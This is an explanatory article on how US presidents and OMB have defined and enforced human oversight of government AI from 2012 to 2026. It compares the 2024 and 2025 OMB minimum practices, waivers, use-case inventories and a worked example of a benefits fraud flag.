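# Human oversight in US executive-branch AI policy, from Obama to Trump's second term

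## What human oversight means in federal AI policy, and who sets the rules

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people can watch, question, correct or stop an AI system, or answer for what it does. US presidents and the departments under them have written most of the federal rules on it. The Pentagon issued the first major one in November 2012, under Barack Obama, for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Donald Trump, Joe Biden and then Trump again added rules for civilian agencies, for the military and intelligence services, and for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These rules include both binding orders and requests that a company may decline.

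Federal documents use the word "oversight" loosely. A president's requirement for human oversight could mean that a person must check each decision, that someone must be able to switch the system off, or only that an official must answer for the result afterwards.

### Four kinds of oversight

In case-by-case review, a person reviews each of the system's outputs before it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer might read a claimant's file before sending a denial that software recommended. Officials use the term "human in the loop" when nothing happens until the person acts.

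Operator control concerns the running system more than any single decision. Someone watches how the system performs and can correct it or shut it off. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026, requires defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" (quoted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Research Service, 2026).

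Accountability means that a particular official or commander answers for what the system does, whether or not that person saw its output. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, commanders who authorize the use of such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, although the weapon may then select its own targets.

External checking means that people outside the company that built a model examine it. Under Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to study a new model before other trusted partners receive it.

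An agency can have one of these kinds of oversight without the others. For example, an agency whose system screens millions of payments for fraud can name a responsible official and give its engineers an off switch, but have nobody reading the individual flags. Or clerks may read every flag but have no power to fix the faulty threshold that produces them. A government test of the underlying model before its release would address neither problem. Case-by-case review also takes staff time for every decision, while naming a responsible official takes a signature, so an agency that is free to choose what "oversight" means has a reason to choose the kind that takes less work.

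### The instruments and who enforces them

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. Courts and Congress have nonetheless long accepted that presidents have this power. An order has the force of law only where it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Under a procedure John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and then to the attorney general for legal review. Presidents have skipped these steps for important orders, with no legal consequence. An order binds departments and their staff, and the president enforces it by instructing, overruling or firing people.

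A national security memorandum serves the same purpose for defense, intelligence and related agencies. Biden's are abbreviated NSM and Trump's NSPM. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive's label does not change its legal effect. The label does affect whether the directive must be published. Executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless they lack general legal effect or apply only to federal agencies and employees. A presidential memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has general applicability and legal effect, according to Richards. The White House's national security staff and agency heads enforce national security memorandums, largely out of public view.

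For civilian agencies, most of the practical detail is one level down, in OMB memoranda. The OMB director issues them, and they bind the agencies they cover. M-24-10, for example, is the tenth memorandum of fiscal year 2024. OMB has leverage because it reviews every agency's budget request and can demand plans and reports, but it cannot fine an agency or compensate people harmed by a bad decision.

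The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary issues Pentagon directives. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War.) A directive binds the armed services, the military commands and the defense agencies. Commanders enforce it through the chain of command, and senior officials can enforce it earlier by refusing to approve a weapon. It affects weapons makers indirectly, through what the Pentagon will buy.

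Contract clauses apply to companies directly, but they bind only the agency and the supplier that agreed to them. If the supplier breaks the terms, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. The supplier can also hold the government to the terms, which is important when they limit what the government may do with a model.

Nothing enforces a voluntary commitment except the company itself and any embarrassment a broken promise brings. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced such an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A headline from the entertainment news site Deadline, repeated in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the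 pact "morally binding," which is accurate, but a court could not enforce a moral obligation.

### Why most of the rules bind agencies and not companies

Presidents direct the executive branch because the Constitution puts them at its head. It gives them no similar authority over private firms, so they generally need a statute to direct those. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave Truman that power.

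Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a concurring opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. It is uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Without a statute behind it, an order requiring a private developer to keep a person in control of its model would probably fall in that zone at best.

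The president can get around this by using a statute written for another purpose. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Richards gives the example of Trump invoking it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry processors running during the pandemic. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same act to make developers of powerful models report to the government. A president can also write conditions into federal purchases, or direct agencies that already regulate an industry to apply their existing powers to AI. If none of these options works, the president can ask companies to act voluntarily.

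Trump's June 2026 order relies mostly on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing or clearance before release. As of July 2026, no federal rule required developers to have a model evaluated before release, though proposed legislation would. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. According to the same analysis, the administration had required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that every government request will be voluntary, even though the published framework is.

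Citizens have even fewer ways to enforce an executive order. Like most executive orders, Trump's first order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ends with a disclaimer that it creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". The Supreme Court also held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions.

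People can still sue an agency over what it did in carrying out an order, but they have to show that it broke a statute or the Constitution. Breaking the president's instructions is not normally enough. Suppose an agency stops someone's disability payments because of a software score and skips a human check that OMB requires. The claimant could argue that the agency misapplied the benefits law or denied the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The missing check might help as evidence, but it would not usually be a ground for the suit. The people best placed to notice the omission and act on it are therefore inside the government: the agency's managers, its inspector general, OMB, and members of Congress, who can cut off a program's funding.

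### The American AI Initiative and the main documents since 2012

Trump's 2019 order, EO 13859, started the American AI Initiative, a strategy for keeping the country ahead in AI research and deployment. It required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a budget priority, and all agencies to look for federal data and models that outside researchers could use. It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, 180 days to plan the government's part in technical standards. The order's stated principles included protecting civil liberties, privacy and public trust, but it did not require a person to review an AI system's decision or to be able to stop the system. It defined AI in terms of spending, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list of what those investments include.

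Its lasting contribution to oversight was a procedure in which the president states a policy, OMB turns it into requirements and the agencies write plans. The White House gave OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI, with a draft for public comment first, and gave agencies with regulatory powers another 180 days to submit plans consistent with it. OMB issued the final memorandum in November 2020, about 15 months late. Later presidents have used the same procedure, and a delay at any step delays the policy's practical effect by the same amount.

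The table lists the main documents on human oversight, along with a few that set the terms for them.

| Date | President | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 21, 2012 | Obama | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons |
| Feb 11, 2019 | Trump | EO 13859 | The American AI Initiative |
| Nov 17, 2020 | Trump | OMB memorandum M-21-06 | How agencies should regulate AI in the private sector |
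| Dec 3, 2020 | Trump | EO 13960 | Principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI |
| Oct 27, 2022 | Biden | Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Jan 25, 2023 | Biden | Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised | Updated policy on autonomous weapons |
| Jul 21, 2023 | Biden | Voluntary commitments | Safety pledges by seven AI companies |
| Oct 30, 2023 | Biden | EO 14110 | Broad AI safety order, with reporting duties for developers |
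| Mar 28, 2024 | Biden | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | Minimum practices for consequential AI in civilian agencies |
| Sep 24, 2024 | Biden | OMB memorandum M-24-18 | Buying AI responsibly |
| Oct 24, 2024 | Biden | NSM-25 and companion framework | AI in national security agencies |
| Jan 20, 2025 | Trump | EO 14148 | Revocation of EO 14110, among many other orders |
| Jan 23, 2025 | Trump | EO 14179 | Review of actions that agencies took under EO 14110 |
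| Apr 3, 2025 | Trump | OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | New rules for agencies' use and purchase of AI |
| Jul 23, 2025 | Trump | AI Action Plan | The second Trump administration's AI strategy |
| Dec 11, 2025 | Trump | EO 14365 | A national policy framework, aimed at state AI laws |
| Jun 2, 2026 | Trump | EO 14409 | Cybersecurity, and voluntary government access to models before release |
| Jun 5, 2026 | Trump | NSPM-11 | Adoption and controllability of AI in national security |
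| Sep 29, 2026 | Trump | EO 14434 and industry accord | "Super Intelligence" as the official term; company pledges |

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The last order in the table, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations and then held a poll on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super" over "superior" intelligence.

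For now, the new term covers exactly what federal law already defined as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set. It does not refer to machines that surpass people, which is what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. Agencies therefore owed the public the same human checks on September 30 as on September 28.

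That could change if Congress acts. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress narrows or widens that definition, the laws that rely on it could cover different systems. Meanwhile, usage is mixed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that in early December a State Department page on a supply-chain initiative used both terms, and half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Anyone looking for the federal rules now has to search under both names.

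## Rules for AI that civilian agencies use on the public

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets the current rules for AI that civilian agencies use on the public. It contains seven minimum practices, which are safeguards that an agency must have in place to use AI in consequential decisions. The Biden-era memo it replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, had fifteen. In 2025 OMB merged or reworded most of them and dropped a few, including the duty to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. Both memos build on an order from the end of Trump's first term.

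### Trump's principles of 2020

Trump signed that order, EO 13960, on December 3, 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). It set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI outside defense and national security, a few of which concern human control. Agencies had to ensure that "human roles and responsibilities are clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned". They also had to test their systems regularly and train the staff who design, buy and use them. The order said agencies should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departed from its intended use. Lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation, whereas the "shall" that the order used for testing creates a duty.

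In the previous section's terms, the order provided accountability with some operator control. It did not require a person to look at individual decisions or give the public a way to contest them.

Agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. If a use conflicted with the principles, the agency had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire it. It then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". The order did not cover independent regulatory agencies, AI built into ordinary products such as word processors, or research and development.

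The principles needed detailed instructions from OMB, and those took more than three years to arrive. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, recount that Congress required such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020. With no memo out by 2022, it repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act and told OMB to draw on EO 13960. (Friedler, a computer scientist, worked in the Biden White House, where she helped write the AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10. Selbst is a law professor.)

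### The AI Bill of Rights and Biden's 2023 order

In the meantime, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had worked out in more detail what people could expect from an automated system. Its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a nonbinding white paper, followed a year of public engagement.

The last of its five principles is about access to a person. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* says people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human where appropriate. If the system fails or makes a mistake, they should have timely access to someone who can correct it. For such a review to work, OSTP says, the organization has to staff it properly and publish average and maximum waiting times. When a reviewer overturns a decision, someone has to replace the old decision everywhere it was sent and undo its consequences.

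The examples show why the details matter. In one, a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files had slight discrepancies, and they lost wages and tax refunds with no chance to explain themselves to a person. In another, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She found the explanation herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

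OSTP also wanted a person to consider any high-risk matter, such as a prison sentence or medical care, before an automated system intervened directly in it, but neither OMB memo requires as much.

Biden's EO 14110, signed in October 2023, gave part of the Blueprint legal force inside the government. Section 10.1 directed OMB to require minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", practices from the Blueprint such as notice that an agency is using AI, checks for discriminatory effects, continuous monitoring, and "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI". OMB published a 26-page draft for comment two days after Biden signed the order, according to Friedler and Selbst.

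The order also named the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so one with a high tolerance could follow the guide and change very little. OMB instead chose the harms that every agency had to guard against, as the Blueprint had done.

### Which uses the memos cover

Both memos use the same broad statutory definition of AI. OMB specified that "no system should be considered too simple" to count, so even a basic statistical formula qualifies if its weights are fitted to data. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, scores patients' health risks with logistic regression, a method far older than modern AI. Software that only follows rules people wrote does not qualify. If an agency replaced a statistical model with a hand-written checklist, the memos would no longer apply, even if the checklist made more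 mistakes.

The minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies, and M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. The practices also do not apply to state governments. M-24-10 did not require federal agencies to make the practices a condition of financial assistance, and M-25-21 covers only AI that federal agencies, or others on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. Because states run unemployment insurance, the unemployment insurance case in the Blueprint would probably fall outside both memos.

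For AI within their scope, M-24-10 and M-25-21 each use a general definition and a list of examples. In both memos, the definition depends on whether the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. M-24-10 had two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and required extra practices for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 combines the two into "high-impact AI", with one set of practices for all of it.

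The memos differ more in how they treat the listed uses. In 2024 OMB presumed that a listed use was covered if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 presumption applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. "An appropriate agency official" can exempt a listed use by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer reports this to OMB on request. Agencies must still publish summaries of these decisions. A listed tool that significantly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it was therefore presumed to be covered in 2024, but may not be covered now.

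OMB also shortened the list. Friedler and Selbst point out that it removed election systems and a long set of education uses. It also removed detecting emotions or deception, screening tenants, choosing whom to audit and advising on child custody. The entry on jobs now covers only federal employment, although OMB added the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams. A use removed from the list can still fall under the rules, since the 2025 definition still mentions education, housing, insurance and credit, but the agency now has to recognize for itself that the use affects them. The 2024 definition of safety-impacting AI included environmental damage, but the 2025 definition does not mention it.

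### The minimum practices compared

The table follows the order of M-24-10. An asterisk marks practices that applied only to rights-impacting AI.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data quality; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, benefits, data, effects on rights, costs, and a signature accepting the risk | Reworded |
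| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real ones | To reflect expected real-world outcomes, with a plan for reducing risks | Kept, with less detail |
| Independent evaluation | By an office with no direct part in development | By an agency reviewer with no part in development, within the impact assessment | Kept, with a smaller role |
| Ongoing monitoring | For declining performance and changing effects on rights and safety | For harm to performance and security, including possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law | Reworded |
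| Periodic human review | At least yearly and after major changes, with new tests | Periodic, "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Response to new risks | Reduce them, for example with more human intervention, or stop | "Appropriate mitigations", or stop | Reworded |
| Operator training | Includes the tendency to defer to machines | Covers "associated risks" in general | Reworded |
| Human oversight and intervention | Agency identifies what AI may not do alone | Agency ensures oversight "suitable" for the use | Reworded |
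| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, and notice to people using the service | Inventory kept elsewhere in the memo | Notice to service users dropped |
| Equity assessment* | Test for disparities between groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe any data on protected classes and plans to reduce unlawful discrimination | Mostly dropped |
| Public consultation* | Consult affected communities and seek public feedback | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate | Reworded |
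| Monitoring for discrimination* | A separate duty | Part of general monitoring | Merged |
| Notice of an adverse decision* | Required | Absent | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal* | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate, for all high-impact AI | Kept, reworded |
| Opt-out to a human* | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, when possible | Dropped for regular use |

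Under both memos, an agency must stop using a system that does not meet the practices unless it has a waiver. M-24-10 set a compliance deadline of December 1, 2024, with possible extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document that they had adopted the practices. It also exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the pilots must still follow the practices where practicable.

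The 2025 memo gives independent reviewers less say than they had under the 2024 practices. In 2024, an office outside the development team had to check that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Under the 2025 memo, the reviewer writes down concerns and passes them to the official who accepts the risk, and that official decides. The official's signature gives Congress or an inspector general one person to question, which the 2024 practices did not guarantee. OMB wants agencies to place the authority to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably with someone who also answers for the program's results. Such a person knows the work well but may be under pressure to get the system running.

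Both memos require agencies to train operators to "interpret and act on the AI's output". M-24-10 also required agencies to train them to "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)". Automation bias is the tendency to favor a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. M-25-21 replaced that wording with "manage associated risks", which could still include teaching staff about automation bias but no longer requires it.

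The oversight clause in M-24-10, from 2024, required each agency to identify decisions in which AI was "not permitted to act without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". The 2025 version requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Neither puts a human in the loop for every decision, but M-24-10 made agencies identify which decisions needed additional oversight, and an auditor could ask to see the result. An agency can meet the 2025 requirement without identifying those decisions.

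The memos also differ on when agencies must provide a fail-safe. M-24-10 required one that minimized the risk of significant harm whenever a person could not practicably step in at once. M-25-21 requires one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", so an AI system could operate without either safeguard if neither seems practical.

The appeals requirement stayed largely the same. M-24-10 required "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate", through a process for people who wanted to contest the AI's effects on them. M-25-21 requires "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". Agencies can use their existing appeals process under either memo. The newer requirement is broader in scope, covering all high-impact AI rather than only rights-impacting uses. But M-24-10 also required some other form of human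 oversight where an appeal was impossible, and OMB dropped that requirement in M-25-21.

### A fraud flag under three sets of rules

Suppose a federal agency pays a monthly benefit to individuals. It buys a machine-learning tool that scores each claim for signs of fraud, and its payment system holds any claim that scores above 80 out of 100. A woman has just married, changed her surname and moved. Her claim scores 86, so the system holds her first payment.

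Under EO 13960, issued in 2020, the agency would have had to assign responsibility for the tool, test it regularly, and normally list it in the public inventory. The order would not have required anyone to review this claim before the hold took effect. The agency had to give "relevant information" about its AI to "appropriate stakeholders", but an inventory entry could arguably satisfy that requirement, so the claimant might never have learned that she had a score. The order created no rights she could enforce, so any appeal would have come from the law governing the benefit.

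In 2024, M-24-10 listed fraud detection in government services among the uses presumed to be rights-impacting. An agency using a tool for this had to decide whether the tool could put a hold on a payment without further human oversight. If not, an investigator would check the flag. If there were too many claims to check immediately, the agency needed a fail-safe, such as releasing the money after ten days unless someone confirmed the suspicion. The agency also had to test whether the tool worked significantly worse for some groups. Women change surnames more often than men, so a tool that reacts to name changes might well fail that test.

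The claimant would probably have received a notice as well. OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of an adverse decision that agencies had to tell people about. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. An active criminal investigation could justify delaying it. If an investigator had cleared the flag before the payment was due, the agency would have had no adverse decision to report. The claimant could ask for a person to reconsider the hold but could not opt out of the screening, because M-24-10 exempted tools used solely against fraud from the opt-out rule.

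OMB's 2025 list of uses presumed to be high-impact still includes fraud detection, so the presumption applies if the score is a principal basis for the hold. Because the hold here is automatic, the agency could hardly argue that it isn't. If the agency puts an investigator between the score and the hold, however, an official could reason that the investigator's judgment is the principal basis and that the tool is no longer high-impact. OMB anticipated part of this problem by noting that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But the agency still has some room to argue, which gives it an incentive to add one human check because doing so might remove the duty to provide the others.

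If the tool remains high-impact, the agency chooses what oversight is "suitable". The claimant should have access to a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The benefit law or the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure may entitle her to a letter about the hold, but M-25-21 does not require the letter to mention the software. She can still appeal, but she is unlikely to argue that her new surname caused an error in the score if she doesn't know there was a score. If the agency has certified the tool as a pilot, her access to a human review also depends on what the agency considers practicable.

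### Whether the rewrite was justified

The administration argues that excessive process kept useful technology out of government. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new memos, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker, then a senior OSTP official, said the memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", as GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reported.

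The argument is plausible, because fifteen practices take staff time and people are worse off when a tool that would speed up their claims arrives a year late. M-25-21 makes agencies consider this by requiring impact assessments to cover the effects of "using or not using AI". But neither official identified a practice in M-24-10 that had delayed a particular system. The practices had also been compulsory for only four months when OMB replaced them, so they had little time to slow anything down, although preparing for them may have caused delays earlier. Old procurement processes were already a problem before M-24-10.

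The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, provides some outside support. It found that the growing body of AI guidance, on top of the existing purchasing rules, could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate. They particularly struggled to tell when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen. That is a good reason to write clearer instructions, but a weaker one to stop telling people about decisions that affect them.

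Friedler and Selbst make the most detailed case that the 2025 rules weakened protection. They read the removal of individual notices and opt-outs as a move from individual rights toward managing risk in general. They also note that the words "equity" and "bias" have disappeared. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce harmful disparities between groups even where these were legal, while M-25-21 refers to unlawful discrimination and "appropriate mitigations". They expect some officials to use this wording as cover for doing little.

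A separate Trump order, EO 14281, adds to this concern. It rejects the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if no one intended to discriminate. A fraud tool that doesn't use a claimant's sex can still delay women's payments more often than men's, and disparate impact is the doctrine that would usually apply. An agency that follows the administration's view could therefore find such a disparity and conclude that it had no legal duty to fix it.

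Friedler had a part in the earlier documents, so she has a stake in the comparison, but the missing clauses are easy to confirm from the two texts. M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and she and Selbst accept that OMB may have cut some passages just for length, since agencies had already had the longer explanation for a year.

The ACLU welcomed the 2024 version's broad scope and greater openness about waivers, but called on policymakers to fill the remaining gaps. In 2025 the group again stressed testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

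Friedler and Selbst had criticisms, but they were struck most by how much stayed the same. The definition of AI did not change. Agencies still have chief AI officers, public inventories and a duty to stop using systems that fail the minimum practices. This is partly because two statutes require OMB to issue guidance and neither Biden nor Trump rescinded EO 13960. Some of the people stayed the same too, including Parker, who held White House AI posts under Trump, Biden and Trump again.

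The evidence supports both the continuity and the criticism. An official who runs an AI program would find most of the 2025 requirements familiar. The claimant in the example would notice more of a difference, because OMB mainly removed requirements whose effects she would have seen: notice that software was involved and, for tools other than fraud detectors, the option of a human alternative.

### Hiring tools, staff cuts and AI agents in 2026

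OMB does not appear to have revised M-25-21 by early December 2026, but other agencies have been interpreting it, and what counts as a principal basis has mattered in practice. In August the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued a memo meant to encourage AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the memo concluded that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management, presumably high-impact AI. Yet OMB's own list includes "pre-employment screening" for federal jobs. The two positions are compatible only if a person makes the real decision and the tool merely helps. That may be true when a recruiter reads every application, but it is harder to believe when the recruiter reads only the twenty that the software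 ranked highest.

Staffing is another difficulty. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. M-25-21 does not require a person to approve every output, so an agency can drop that review in many cases without breaking the rules. It cannot as easily cut the people who hear appeals, and it may well face more appeals if it stops checking decisions beforehand.

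OMB does not seem to have issued separate guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. But M-25-21 covers fully autonomous systems, and its definition of high-impact AI includes actions as well as decisions, so an agent that rejected benefit claims would need the same testing, oversight and appeals as the fraud tool. Most current agents also run on generative models, and agencies had to write policies on generative AI with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms" by the end of 2025.

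M-25-21 is less clear about an agent that handles a claim from start to finish, for example by reading the documents, requesting a missing form, calculating the payment and drafting the letter. The memo does not specify whether that is one use of AI or four. An agency that assesses each step separately could decide that none of them is a principal basis for the outcome, even though no person did any of the work.

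## Waivers, inventories and compliance in civilian agencies

The civilian rules apply to each use of AI separately, so an agency first has to list its uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work. The same chatbot could therefore count as one use case or several, depending on how an agency describes what its staff do with it.

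The resulting AI use-case inventory covers uses in development, in pilots and in full operation, plus those the agency recently retired. It excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. In 2025 OMB also let agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as drafting documents or summarizing long reports, unless a particular use is high-impact.

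### From the inventory to the off switch

An official next decides whether the use is high-impact. If it is, the seven minimum practices apply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system, but OMB allows this only if following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A hospital might argue, for instance, that patients would die if it had to wait for an independent review of a tool that detects sepsis. The officer has to explain the decision in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, and recertify the waiver every year. Without a waiver, the agency has to comply or stop using the system.

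OMB defined the exemption for pilots loosely, setting no limit on their number of users or duration. M-24-10 had no comparable exemption, although it encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing. The change affects many systems. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage of development were in pilots or not yet deployed.

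### What chief AI officers decide, and who finds out

Every agency must have a chief AI officer. At least 57 had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. At the two dozen or so major agencies, the officer must be a senior executive and serves as vice-chair of an AI governance board led by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. The same person who is supposed to increase the agency's use of AI also oversees its risks and decides when the agency can skip a safeguard.

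| Decision under M-25-21 | Who makes it | What OMB receives | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use belongs in the inventory | The agency; the chief AI officer maintains the list | The inventory, yearly | The inventory, minus anything the law protects |
| A use on OMB's list is not really high-impact | An agency official; the chief AI officer can reverse it | The written reasons, on request | A summary |
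| A pilot can go ahead without the full practices | The chief AI officer | Its status as a pilot | Its status as a pilot |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An official the agency chooses | Mostly multiple-choice answers about safeguards; more on request | The same answers, for deployed uses |
| A practice does not have to apply | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate this | A report within 30 days | A summary with the justification |

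OMB doesn't approve any of these decisions in advance. Under M-24-10 it controlled only extensions of the compliance deadline, and M-25-21 has no extensions.

An agency may withhold an AI use from the public list if disclosure would conflict with the law, but not to avoid embarrassment. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency still has to publish how many practices it waived. An agency with nothing to report has to say so. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General has a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* page that it has no high-impact determinations or waivers.

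Agencies' public AI inventories can omit many uses. In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research and development projects.

### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

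OMB published two totals for 2024, and news reports have compared 2025 with both of them.

| | 2024, as of December 16 | 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses subject to the minimum practices | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 13% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Category | Rights- or safety-impacting | Rights- or safety-impacting | High-impact |

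Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% rise in use cases from the December figure. Brookings calculated a 69% rise from the January figure, which is the better baseline because more agencies had reported by then.

The agencies that reported late probably included the Justice Department. The number of rights- or safety-impacting uses rose by 124 between the two counts, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists exactly 124 for Justice. In *AI in Action*, published in mid-January, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, named the four agencies with the most uses. Justice was not among them, though its 240 uses would have put it second. Justice and Veterans Affairs together had more than three-quarters of the 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses. The Department of Health and Human Services had 271 uses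 in all but classified only four as affecting rights or safety.

From 2024 to 2025 the number of covered uses rose while their share fell. Neither change reliably measures how much risky AI the government uses, because OMB changed the category in between. To see the effect of the new category, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that had been rights- or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at Justice, such as software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses became high-impact although they had not been rights- or safety-impacting.

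The total also changed for other reasons. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and told FedScoop that it had started to include research and development it hadn't reported before (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the share of covered uses falls from 16.6% to about 14%, a smaller drop than with NASA included. Reporting everyday tools collectively has the opposite effect because it keeps low-risk uses out of the total.

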